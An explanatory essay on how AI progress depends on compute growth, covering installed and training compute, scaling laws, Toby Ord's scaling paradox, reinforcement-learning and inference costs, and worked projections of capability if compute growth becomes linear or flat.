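# How AI progress changes when computing power stops growing exponentially

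## Compute, spending and the growth behind recent AI progress

Present-day AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the network, which means running it over very large amounts of data and adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and so does running the finished system for its users. The computing power used for both is called compute. For more than a decade, developers have trained their leading models with several times more compute each year than the year before, and the models have become steadily more capable.

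That growth costs money and requires chips, buildings and electricity, whose production can't keep multiplying forever. At some point compute will stop growing exponentially, though it may still grow by a roughly fixed amount each year. If AI progress has needed compute to multiply every year, what happens to progress then?

### Installed compute and training compute

Installed compute is the stock of AI chips working in data centres at a given moment, weighted by their speed. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By the end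 of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running, since a chip can take a quarter or two to enter service after it is sold.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in one training run, while installed compute is the maximum rate at which the available hardware can perform them. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ FLOP in 2020, and Epoch AI estimates 2×10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5×10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra, both released in 2023. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is the one for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at roughly 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

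The distinction matters in a slowdown because a developer whose stock of chips stops growing can still perform as many operations next year as this year, and use them to train new models. With a million H100-equivalents, it could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI passed that mark during 2025. Its stock grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. About half of that capacity went to research and training in 2025, and the rest served customers. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer therefore has some room to enlarge its biggest run faster than its stock by moving chips from other uses.

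### What training compute consists of

Four factors, multiplied together, give the compute of a training run:

*training compute = spending on chips × price-performance × share of chips used × length of the run*

Spending here means the cost of the chips in the stock, whether the developer owns or rents them. Price-performance is the computing speed, in operations per second, that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Spending multiplied by price-performance gives the stock's total computing speed. Multiplying that speed by the fraction of chips assigned to the run and by the run's length in seconds gives the number of operations in the run.

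Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips in late 2025 bought about 1.4×10¹² bit-operations per second, or some 9×10¹⁰ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Ten billion dollars' worth of chips thus has a peak speed of 9×10²⁰ operations per second, and half of these chips, running for 100 days, could perform a little under 4×10²⁷ FLOP. A real run performs fewer because chips stand idle while data moves between them. Assuming they reach 40% of their peak, the run comes to about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP, three times the training compute of Grok 4. This fraction, called utilization, is strictly a fifth factor, but it explains little of the growth because it grew by a factor of only about 1.1 a year across the 22 models for which Epoch AI had data.

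Growth rates that multiply can be added when they are expressed in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that frontier training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, the cost of training by 3.5 and price-performance by 1.49. In orders of magnitude, cost contributes 0.54 a year and price-performance 0.17, for a total of 0.71, almost exactly the observed 0.70. The close fit is partly luck, because the periods do not quite match (the price-performance series begins only in 2023). The proportions are still believable, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending. Better chips have helped, but on these figures more than three quarters of the growth came from paying for more chip-time.

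Part of that chip-time came from longer runs. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. But a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. If the trend continues, developers will reach that length around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. The share of chips used in a single run is also limited, since it cannot exceed 100%. Once both factors reach their limits, only spending and price-performance can make the largest runs larger.

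Price-performance rises unevenly, and its measured rate is uncertain. The estimate of 49% a year has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It covers eighteen months of growth at only 6% a year, followed by a period when price-performance roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Epoch's article on frontier labs uses a longer-run figure of about 30%. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart of an older and longer series, warns that such figures are based on theoretical peak speeds and purchase prices, and exclude the cost of electricity, cooling and buildings.

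Capital expenditure, or capex, does include those other costs. Here it means a year's spending on chips, data centres and their power supply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the largest single systems, which have more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and draw as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world economic output.

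Computing power can keep growing after spending on chips levels off, because chips bought in one year stay in use in later years. If the world spent a trillion dollars on chips every year and chips never improved, the stock would still grow by the same number of chips each year until old ones wore out as fast as new ones arrived. If price-performance kept improving, each year's trillion would buy more computing power than the last, and growth would remain exponential, though much slower than before.

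### Exponential, linear and flat

Several quite different futures go by the name of a slowdown. In the table compute starts at 1 in each case.

| Path | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, five times a year | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 | 9.8 million |
| Slower exponential, twice a year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Linear, plus 4 a year | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 41 |
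| Plateau after the first year | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After four years, the doubling path reaches 16 times the starting compute and the linear path reaches 17 times. After ten years, they differ by a factor of 25, because the ratio of each year's compute to the previous year's stays constant on the doubling path and shrinks on the linear one. Doubling adds 0.30 orders of magnitude every year. The linear path adds the same amount of compute each year, but this amounts to 0.70 orders of magnitude in the first year, 0.12 in the fourth and less than 0.05 in the tenth.

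The exponential growth of AI compute has already slowed more than once. Frontier training compute grew faster before about 2018 than after. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that this was because early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, whereas runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. Growth in the supply of chips has since slowed too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. They also mention signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of computing power has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but a stock cannot outgrow its additions for long, so its growth will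 settle at about 2.5-fold a year if sales keep growing at that rate.

### Where the trends stand

The compute used to train frontier models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, according to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI. Its November 2026 dashboard shows a factor of 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020. Capability has also grown quickly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis found that frontier scores had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before then. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a new record of 174, which is above this trend. The previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 169.

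The compute growth figure is well supported for the years up to 2024. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4 times a year would give 1×10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and growth of 5 times a year would give 3×10²⁵. The estimate for GPT-4, released that month, lies between the two. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, a span of five years, growth averaged about 4.3 times a year. The evidence for more recent training runs is weaker because the leading companies have published little about them. OpenAI's stock of chips quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, which fits the trend but isn't direct evidence of the size of its training runs.

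The index's scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so only the distance between two models is meaningful, as Globaia explains. At 14 points a year, a 20-point gain takes about 17 months. It is uncertain whether that rate still holds. Epoch's September trend line gives 168 for the week of Fable 5.2's release, with a 90% prediction interval that ends at 174, and the new score is at the very edge of that interval. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, recently investigated Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research.

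Taken at face value, though, the longer trends show compute growing fivefold each year, or by 0.70 orders of magnitude, while the index gains 14 points. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore comes with a gain of 20 points. This pattern, in which multiplying compute by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount of capability, is called logarithmic returns. If the relationship is causal, slower growth in compute would slow the index proportionally, because the index would gain points only as fast as compute gained orders of magnitude.

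But two trends cannot establish that, because anything else that improved steadily over the same years, as algorithms did, would fit the index just as well. Algorithmic progress means better methods that let a model reach the same capability with less compute. Forecasters often combine it with compute into a single quantity, effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods since some reference year. If methods have become four times as efficient since then, 10²⁶ FLOP today are equivalent to 4×10²⁶ FLOP in the reference year.

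That gain has been large. In 2024 Epoch AI attributed about two thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models to scale, which leaves a third for everything else. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Chips improve by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so most of this fall must have come from elsewhere. But this is the price of running models, not training them, and competition between sellers may explain some of the fall, so it doesn't directly measure algorithmic progress in training.

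A bigger difficulty is that the index began rising faster while growth in compute, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, stayed the same. Among models without explicit reasoning, the frontier gained only 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before they answer, have gained 14 a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year throughout, a tenfold increase would have corresponded to about 9 points for models without explicit reasoning and 20 for reasoning models. OpenAI has also published perplexity scores, which measure how poorly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The scores barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress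 over that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning. The scores may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured them, and the later stages use compute as well. Still, they fit badly with the idea that progress came from scaling up the same procedure every year.

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 each year. Effective compute then grows 15 times a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, and each order of magnitude adds about 12 points, compared with 20 when progress is attributed to compute alone. Both accounts predict 14 points a year as long as compute keeps growing fivefold, so data from years in which compute never stopped growing can't be used to tell which is right. If compute stopped growing tomorrow, the account based on compute alone would predict no further gain. The one based on effective compute would predict between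 5 and 6 points a year, provided that methods kept improving at the same rate without extra compute for experiments.

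## How capability responds to more compute

In an experiment, researchers can increase compute while keeping the training method the same, whereas in the industry's history both have changed together. They train many models on the same kind of text with different amounts of compute, then measure each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. At each point in a text, a model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed, averaged over the text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers call the curves they fit to these results scaling laws.

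### Loss as a function of compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss fell smoothly over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Their fit was a power law:

*L = (C₀ / C)^0.050*

L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. When compute increases tenfold, the loss is multiplied by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89. The formula lets the loss fall toward zero, although the researchers noted that the curve must flatten before it gets there. Most sentences can continue in more than one way, so even an ideal predictor would often be wrong.

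Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that limit into the formula. They trained more than 400 models and fitted

*L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β*

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor. The other two terms are the penalties for a model of finite size and for a finite amount of training text. Training takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model sees less text. If a developer strikes the best balance, both penalties shrink at the same rate as compute grows, and the formula becomes

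*L = E + K / C^γ, with γ = αβ / (α + β)*

Hoffmann's values give a γ of about 0.155. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected values give a γ of about 0.178 and a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the same general form but treats it as a local description of the data, because the slope can differ between ranges of compute.

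### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, thinks these curves show nearly the opposite of what people took from them. AI has improved at an impressive rate per year but a terrible rate per unit of compute, which he calls the scaling paradox. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. Developers have achieved one such halving. A second would take another factor of a million, and a third is probably out of reach.

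With Kaplan's exponent, halving the loss takes about a million times more compute, because C^−0.050 halves when compute grows by a factor of 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20 = 1,048,576. This calculation treats the whole loss as error, including the part that no amount of compute can remove. If the formula has a floor and only the loss above it counts as error, the factor is far smaller. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) puts it at roughly 90 using Hoffmann's exponents, and the corrected values lower it to about 50.

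The effect of the floor is clearest when one team fits the same data both ways, as in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026).

| Fit | Floor | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.050 | 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.155 | 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | 50 times |
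| *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, no floor | none | 0.044 | 7,000,000 times |
| *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, with floor | 0.99 | 0.065 | 43,000 times |

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also warns that leaving out the floor can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. Ord's figure of a million is therefore correct for the formula he used, but it overstates how hard it is to remove the error that can be removed.

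That helps less than it might seem to, because little removable error is left. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.97, only 0.16 above the floor. GPT-4 is far beyond the scale of the models used to fit the formula, but if the formula still held there, a tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss from about 1.90 to 1.87. Ord recounts press reports that GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's compute, disappointed OpenAI. That doesn't show that the scaling law failed, since the law predicts a change of only 1.5%. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that with large enough compute budgets the floor dominates completely, and the formula then no longer helps a developer decide how to train.

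People often describe returns to compute as logarithmic, even though the fitted curves are power laws, because the exponents are small. For a small exponent γ, C^−γ is close to 1 − γ ln C, which is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. With Kaplan's exponent, four successive tenfold increases in compute reduce a loss of 100 to 89, 79, 71 and 63. The steps shrink only from 11 points to 8, a departure from a straight line that would be hard to see in noisy data. With Hoffmann's exponent, the loss above the floor falls from 100 to 70, 49, 34 and 24, and the departure is obvious. "Logarithmic returns" is therefore a good description over two or three orders of magnitude, but it is doubtful over ten.

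### From loss to test scores

Nobody buys a model for its loss. Fogelson and colleagues, who work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extend an earlier argument about how loss becomes a score on a benchmark. Suppose an answer has T tokens and counts as correct only if every one of them is right. Ignoring the floor, a model with loss L gets each token right with a probability of about e^−L. If the tokens are independent, the whole answer is right with probability e^−LT. Since L falls as a power of compute,

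*accuracy = exp(−A·T·C^−γ)*

which is an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. With γ at 0.155, a model that starts at 3% would reach 9%, 18%, 30%, 43%, 56%, 66%, 75% and 82% after successive tenfold increases. Between 18% and 56% it gains 12 or 13 points each time, which looks like a straight line. Anyone who saw only that stretch would expect 100% within four more steps, but the curve is already flattening.

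When accuracy is high, the error rate is roughly LT, so halving it means halving the loss, which takes about 90 times the compute. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy cuts errors by a factor of ten and takes around three million times the compute. Engineers count reliability in nines (99% is two nines, 99.9% three), and in this model the number of nines rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Real answers tolerate more errors than the model assumes, because a reasoner can notice a wrong step and go back. The curve's shape still matches what researchers have found. The MIT paper cites work that fitted S-curves to scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as a function of compute.

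A flattening benchmark score is weak evidence that progress has slowed, because the score would flatten even if the loss kept falling as before. This is one reason researchers keep replacing their benchmarks.

### Compute for reinforcement learning and for answering

Training models to predict text is now only one use of compute. Another is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. Reasoning models also use a great deal of compute to write out their working before each answer.

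Returns to this extra working also look logarithmic. Ord's plot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the hardest problems of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, shows its score rising in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, so each equal gain took several times more tokens than the last. Repeated attempts follow a similar pattern. According to Fogelson and colleagues, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts often fits exp(a·k^b), with a and b both negative, which approaches 100% ever more slowly as k grows.

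Increasing compute seems to improve capability less when it is used for reinforcement learning than when it is used for answering. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that a gain which takes 100 times the compute at answering typically takes 10,000 times the compute in reinforcement learning, so each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute gives half as much improvement. He attributes the rapid gains from reinforcement learning to the very small amount of compute it started with, which made enormous increases practical for a while.

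In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord attributes this to RL's sparse training signal. A model learning to predict text gets a correction at every token. In RL, a model may generate more than a million tokens on a long task and then learn only whether it succeeded, which is less than one bit of information. Ord estimates that RL provides around a millionth as much information per FLOP as text prediction. This comparison measures only the amount of information, however, and learning that a long piece of work succeeded may be much more useful than learning which word came next.

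Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough reasoning, using more compute to answer often does look more efficient than using it for reinforcement learning. But it points out that reinforcement learning can also make a model capable of tasks that no amount of reasoning would have solved before, and that comparing the compute each method needs for the same gain leaves this out. Epoch also calls the data on reinforcement learning limited and thinks its efficiency has probably improved considerably since o1 and o3, the OpenAI models that much of the debate is based on.

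A developer pays for training once but pays for answering every time the model is used. Ord calculates that if a company replaces a tenfold increase in training on text with extra reasoning when the model answers, and gets the same result, each use costs ten times as much. Replacing two successive hundredfold increases makes each use cost 10,000 times as much, so work that might have cost a dollar an hour costs $10,000 an hour. Epoch objects that such a price does not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast.

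Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Ord, 2025) argues that these costs are easy to overlook on the charts that companies publish. Charts of Moore's law, the long exponential improvement of computer chips, have a logarithmic vertical axis because the results would otherwise grow too fast to fit on the page, and this axis understates the growth. AI companies' charts of reasoning models have a logarithmic horizontal axis, which compresses the rapidly growing cost and makes steeply diminishing returns look like steady progress.

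Ord discusses a preview of o3, which OpenAI announced in late 2024. It solved around 80% of a set of visual puzzles, compared with about 20% for its predecessor, o1, but used about a thousand times the compute. For each puzzle it made 1,024 separate attempts, each as long as a 50-page paper, and gave the most common answer. Ord puts the cost at tens of thousands of dollars per puzzle, and says his ten-year-old could solve one in minutes. The chart was consistent with o3 being no more efficient than o1 and scoring higher only because it used more compute. The preview had also trained on many puzzles of the same type. When the test's organisers tried the released o3, it scored about 50%.

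Ord still sees value in the result, because an expensive demonstration gives an early view of what will be affordable later. A reader's reply, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, adds that cost per answer may be the wrong test if an answer has to pass some threshold of quality to be useful. A $100,000 query that solved an open research problem would be cheap, even if a $100 query was nearly as good by every ordinary measure.

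### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

The same pattern is much older than language models. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, used decades of records from five fields to estimate how much each field had gained from every tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute | Data points |
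|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecast, 3 days ahead | error falls by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

The United States weather agency's error in forecasting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit between 1972 and 2017. This steady improvement came from growth in the agency's computing power, which increased nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017.

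The records vary widely in quality. Chess, Go and weather have long data series. For protein folding, the researchers searched around 200 papers and could work out the compute in only five cases. The oil result comes from BP alone, because three other companies lacked good data. It assumes that with unchanged computers the success rate would have fallen by 14 points every year as the easy sites ran out. Over the two decades of BP's record, that fall would total far more than 100 points, so the figure of 43 can't be taken literally.

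A more general difficulty is that software improved along with the machines. Thompson and colleagues argue that more compute caused the gains, citing tests by engineers. The weather agency, for instance, can run a forecast for two hours instead of one to see what a computer twice as powerful would achieve before buying it. For chess, however, they also cite a finding that modern software on a single ordinary computer from 1994 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer beat in the 1990s. A statistical split that attributes only 12% of chess progress to factors other than compute must therefore be counting some of the programmers' work as gains from compute.

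The researchers also fitted power laws to the same records and found exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. The power laws fitted about as well as straight lines against the logarithm of compute, somewhat better for Go and somewhat worse for chess. As with the loss, a power law with a small exponent is hard to distinguish from a logarithm over the range observed so far.

### The same progress on different scales

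Chess also shows that it is hard to say whether returns are poor, because the same games can show different returns depending on what one measures. Elo ratings are defined so that adding 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A lead of 242 points therefore means odds of about four to one, or an expected score of about 80%. The rating is the logarithm of another quantity, called Bradley–Terry strength. A player with twice the strength of an opponent wins two games for every one it loses. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 242 points to a chess program's rating, which is a logarithmic return, and multiplies its strength by four, which is a power-law return. More compute no longer raises its chance of beating the human world champion, which is already close to 100% even on a cheap smartphone.

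Measures of general AI capability differ in the same way. Progress adds points to the Epoch Capabilities Index but multiplies METR's time horizon. The index, like a chess rating, infers a hidden capability from many results, and it assumes that each benchmark score is an S-curve in that capability. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured as the time a skilled person needs. METR found that it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The same models over the same years can gain points on the index at a constant rate while their time horizon doubles at a constant rate, so the horizon's growth is not evidence of acceleration that the index does not capture.

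A simple model connects errors with horizons. Suppose a task consists of n steps, each of which fails with probability ε, and one failure ruins everything. The longest task that a model completes with probability q then has

*n ≈ −ln(q) / ε*

steps. At a success rate of 50%, an error rate of 1% per step gives about 69 steps, and 0.1% gives about 693. Halving the errors doubles the horizon, so a slow approach to perfection on one scale is unlimited growth on the other.

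But the model doesn't explain how fast horizons have grown. If errors per step fell no faster than the loss above Hoffmann's floor, fivefold annual growth in compute would lengthen the horizon by only 28% a year, whereas in METR's measurements it has more than tripled each year. Either errors on practical tasks fall much faster than errors in predicting text, or most of the growth has come from something other than compute for training on text. Reinforcement learning and better methods are the obvious candidates.

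Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has used the choice of scale to argue for spending. In his essay *Three Observations* (2025), he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He also claimed that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is super-exponential. If intelligence is log₁₀ C and value is only exponential in intelligence, 10^(k·log₁₀ C), then value equals C^k. With k above 1, ten times the compute yields more than ten times the value, and the poor returns that trouble Ord disappear. If value is super-exponential, it eventually outgrows C^k for any fixed k.

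Altman gave no figures to support that claim, and it would be hard to test because his essay gives "intelligence" no unit apart from the logarithm that defines it. Ord suggests looking at revenue instead. If ten times the compute brought in only five times the revenue, k would be 0.7, and investors might eventually stop paying for more compute.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

Fogelson and colleagues proved theorems about the dependence on scale. They compare two developers that start with the same effective compute, C₀. One keeps raising its spending, so its effective compute grows by a factor of b each year. The other spends a constant amount and gains only from better chips and methods, so its effective compute grows by a smaller factor, a. P(C) is the performance that compute C gives on some measure, and they assume that P is smooth and never falls as compute rises. They study how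 the performance gap after t years, P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀), behaves in the long run.

If the measure has an upper bound, the gap between the two developers shrinks to zero. A quantity that never falls and can't pass a ceiling must approach some limit, and both developers approach the same limit, though the poorer one does so later. This applies to every test with a maximum score of 100% and to the loss.

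For measures without a bound, the gap between two developers whose compute grows at different exponential rates closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, provided the measure grows regularly enough. Suppose both developers start with a compute C of 1, and one's compute grows tenfold a year while the other's doubles. After t years, log₁₀ C is t for the first and 0.3t for the second, so the gap keeps widening. Taking the logarithm again gives log₁₀ t and log₁₀ t − 0.52, so the gap stays constant. Chess ratings, the number of nines and time horizons all rise much faster than this double logarithm, at least on the curves that researchers have fitted to training compute. The paper calls measures on which the gap closes "meek" and the others "mighty".

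The two developers could also represent two possible futures for one industry, with compute growing either fivefold a year or only as fast as chips improve. On a bounded measure, such a slowdown delays progress, but the slower path still approaches the same ceiling. On a measure that rises faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, as chess ratings and time horizons appear to, the slower path falls further and further behind. The same classification holds when the two amounts of compute grow as different powers of time. The theorems don't cover a complete stop, because they require both amounts to keep growing. If an industry's effective compute stopped growing, the industry could remain below the ceiling permanently.

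The bounded case is mathematically close to trivial, and the paper presents it as an immediate consequence of a standard theorem. Its main use is to show how closely related a bounded and an unbounded measure can be. An error rate is bounded, for example, but its reciprocal isn't. In the paper's example, one programmer checks an AI's work every few hours and cares about its accuracy, which can't exceed 100%. Another wants to hand over ever longer jobs. Even if both use the same model, only the second has a lasting reason to pay for the frontier. The theorems describe behavior in the limit and give no dates. On a bounded measure, the gap typically widens before it closes, and the widening could last for many years.

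### Brute force or an ordinary technology

Ord's argument is strongest as a claim about method. Computer scientists usually regard a procedure as brute force, used for lack of a better idea, if each equal improvement multiplies the resources it needs. Most academics who saw that a good result needed a larger experiment than any in their field's history would have looked for another approach. The pioneers of scaling noticed that the experiment would cost about $100 million, which a company could raise. On this reading, the scaling laws revealed an inefficient route to intelligence that nobody had yet funded. But Ord grants that the money was well spent. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the model before, and both times users got something plainly better, although the loss had fallen only a little.

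The usual reply is that a logarithm has no ceiling, so capability keeps rising as long as computing power keeps multiplying, even if each new model seems a smaller advance than its cost would suggest. Chess programs and weather forecasts also improved logarithmically with computing power for half a century, and few people would call weather forecasting a failure. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles, which is also a power law with a small exponent. Solar panels became cheap this way. On this view, AI is unusual in how quickly its developers have been able to multiply computing power.

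The comparison with solar panels is fair, and it supports Ord as much as his critics. Once a factory's yearly output stops growing, each doubling of its cumulative output takes longer than the last. Costs therefore fall more slowly every year, even though the law relating them to cumulative output has not changed.

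## What changes when exponential growth becomes linear

AI developers who bought the same number of chips every year would be in the same position as a solar industry with constant output. Their models would keep improving, but each improvement would take longer than the last. If methods stay fixed, the wait for each improvement depends on how capability responds to compute and how compute grows over time. Better methods would shorten every wait calculated below.

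### Each factor of ten takes ten times as long

Under logarithmic returns,

*K = a · log₁₀ C*

where K is capability, C is compute and a is the number of points that a tenfold increase adds. If compute starts at C₀ and multiplies by b every year, then after t years

*K = a · log₁₀ C₀ + (a · log₁₀ b) · t*

If compute grows by a factor of b each year and each tenfold increase adds a points of capability, capability rises by a · log₁₀ b points a year, however large compute has become. The Epoch Capabilities Index has gained about 20 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, if we attribute the whole gain to compute. At that rate, tripling compute every year adds about 9.5 points a year.

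Now suppose that compute grows by the same amount each year, so that C = C₀(1 + gt), where g is the yearly addition as a share of the starting stock. The rate of progress becomes

*dK/dt = (a / ln 10) · g / (1 + gt)*

The numerator of the last fraction stays fixed while the denominator keeps growing, so progress per year halves by the time compute has doubled and falls to a tenth by the time compute has grown tenfold.

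Compute reaches ten times its starting level after 9/g years, a hundred times after 99/g and a thousand times after 999/g, so the successive waits are 9/g, 90/g and 900/g years. Each factor of ten takes ten times as long as the last but raises capability by the same number of points. Capability never stops rising, but after the first factor of ten the waits soon exceed a human lifetime.

### Four paths for installed compute

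A stock of chips is the sum of past purchases minus the chips that have worn out, so it grows linearly if spending is constant and the chips never improve.

g depends on how fast the stock was growing when purchases levelled off. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A stock that triples smoothly over a year is growing at any moment at a yearly rate of ln 3, or 1.10, times its own size. If buyers held purchases at that rate, g would be 1.10. If they repeated the previous calendar year's total, g would be 0.67, because two thirds of a stock that has tripled in a year is new.

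The table uses the higher figure and sets installed compute at 1 in year 0. Its numbers are illustrative arithmetic, not a forecast.

| Path after year 0 | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Wait for a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at three times a year | 3 | 243 | 59,000 | 3.5 billion | 2.1 years every time |
| Spending flat, price-performance up 1.4 times a year | 2.3 | 15 | 92 | 2,700 | 3.9 years at first, 6.8 in the long run |
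| Spending and price-performance both flat | 2.1 | 6.5 | 12 | 23 | 8 years, then 82 more |
| Both flat, a fifth of chips retired yearly | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 6.4 | never, levels off at 6.5 |

Assuming the index rises 20 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, it would gain 95 points in ten years if computing power kept tripling every year. It would gain 39 if spending stayed flat but price-performance kept improving, 22 if both stayed flat, and 15 if chips also wore out. In the 22-point case, the yearly gain falls from 6.4 points in the first year to 0.8 in the tenth.

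With flat spending and improving chips, growth slows gradually. When spending levels off, purchases are very large compared with everything bought before, so the stock still grows 2.3-fold in the first year, then 1.8-fold and 1.6-fold, and later approaches 1.4-fold. The long-run rate depends entirely on how fast chips improve. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years since the early 2010s. That is slightly slower than 1.4 times a year and would lengthen the long-run wait from 6.8 years to 8.3. The faster rate measured since 2023, 1.49 times a year, would shorten it to 5.8.

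The result for the linear path is less sensitive to the starting assumption than it might seem. If the stock had been growing 2.6-fold a year instead of tripling, a tenfold increase would take 9.4 years instead of 8.2. With tripling and the lower value of g, based on the previous year's total, it would take 13.5 years. In every version, the next tenfold increase takes ten times as long as the first.

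### Retirement turns linear growth into a plateau

Chips fail, and their owners also scrap working ones when newer chips do the same job for less. These losses hardly matter during fast growth. If total computing power has tripled every year, the chips in use five years ago provide only 1/243 of today's total, so scrapping them all would remove less than half a percent. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI finds that older generations tend to make up less than half of the cumulative total about four years after their introduction, simply because so much newer capacity has been added.

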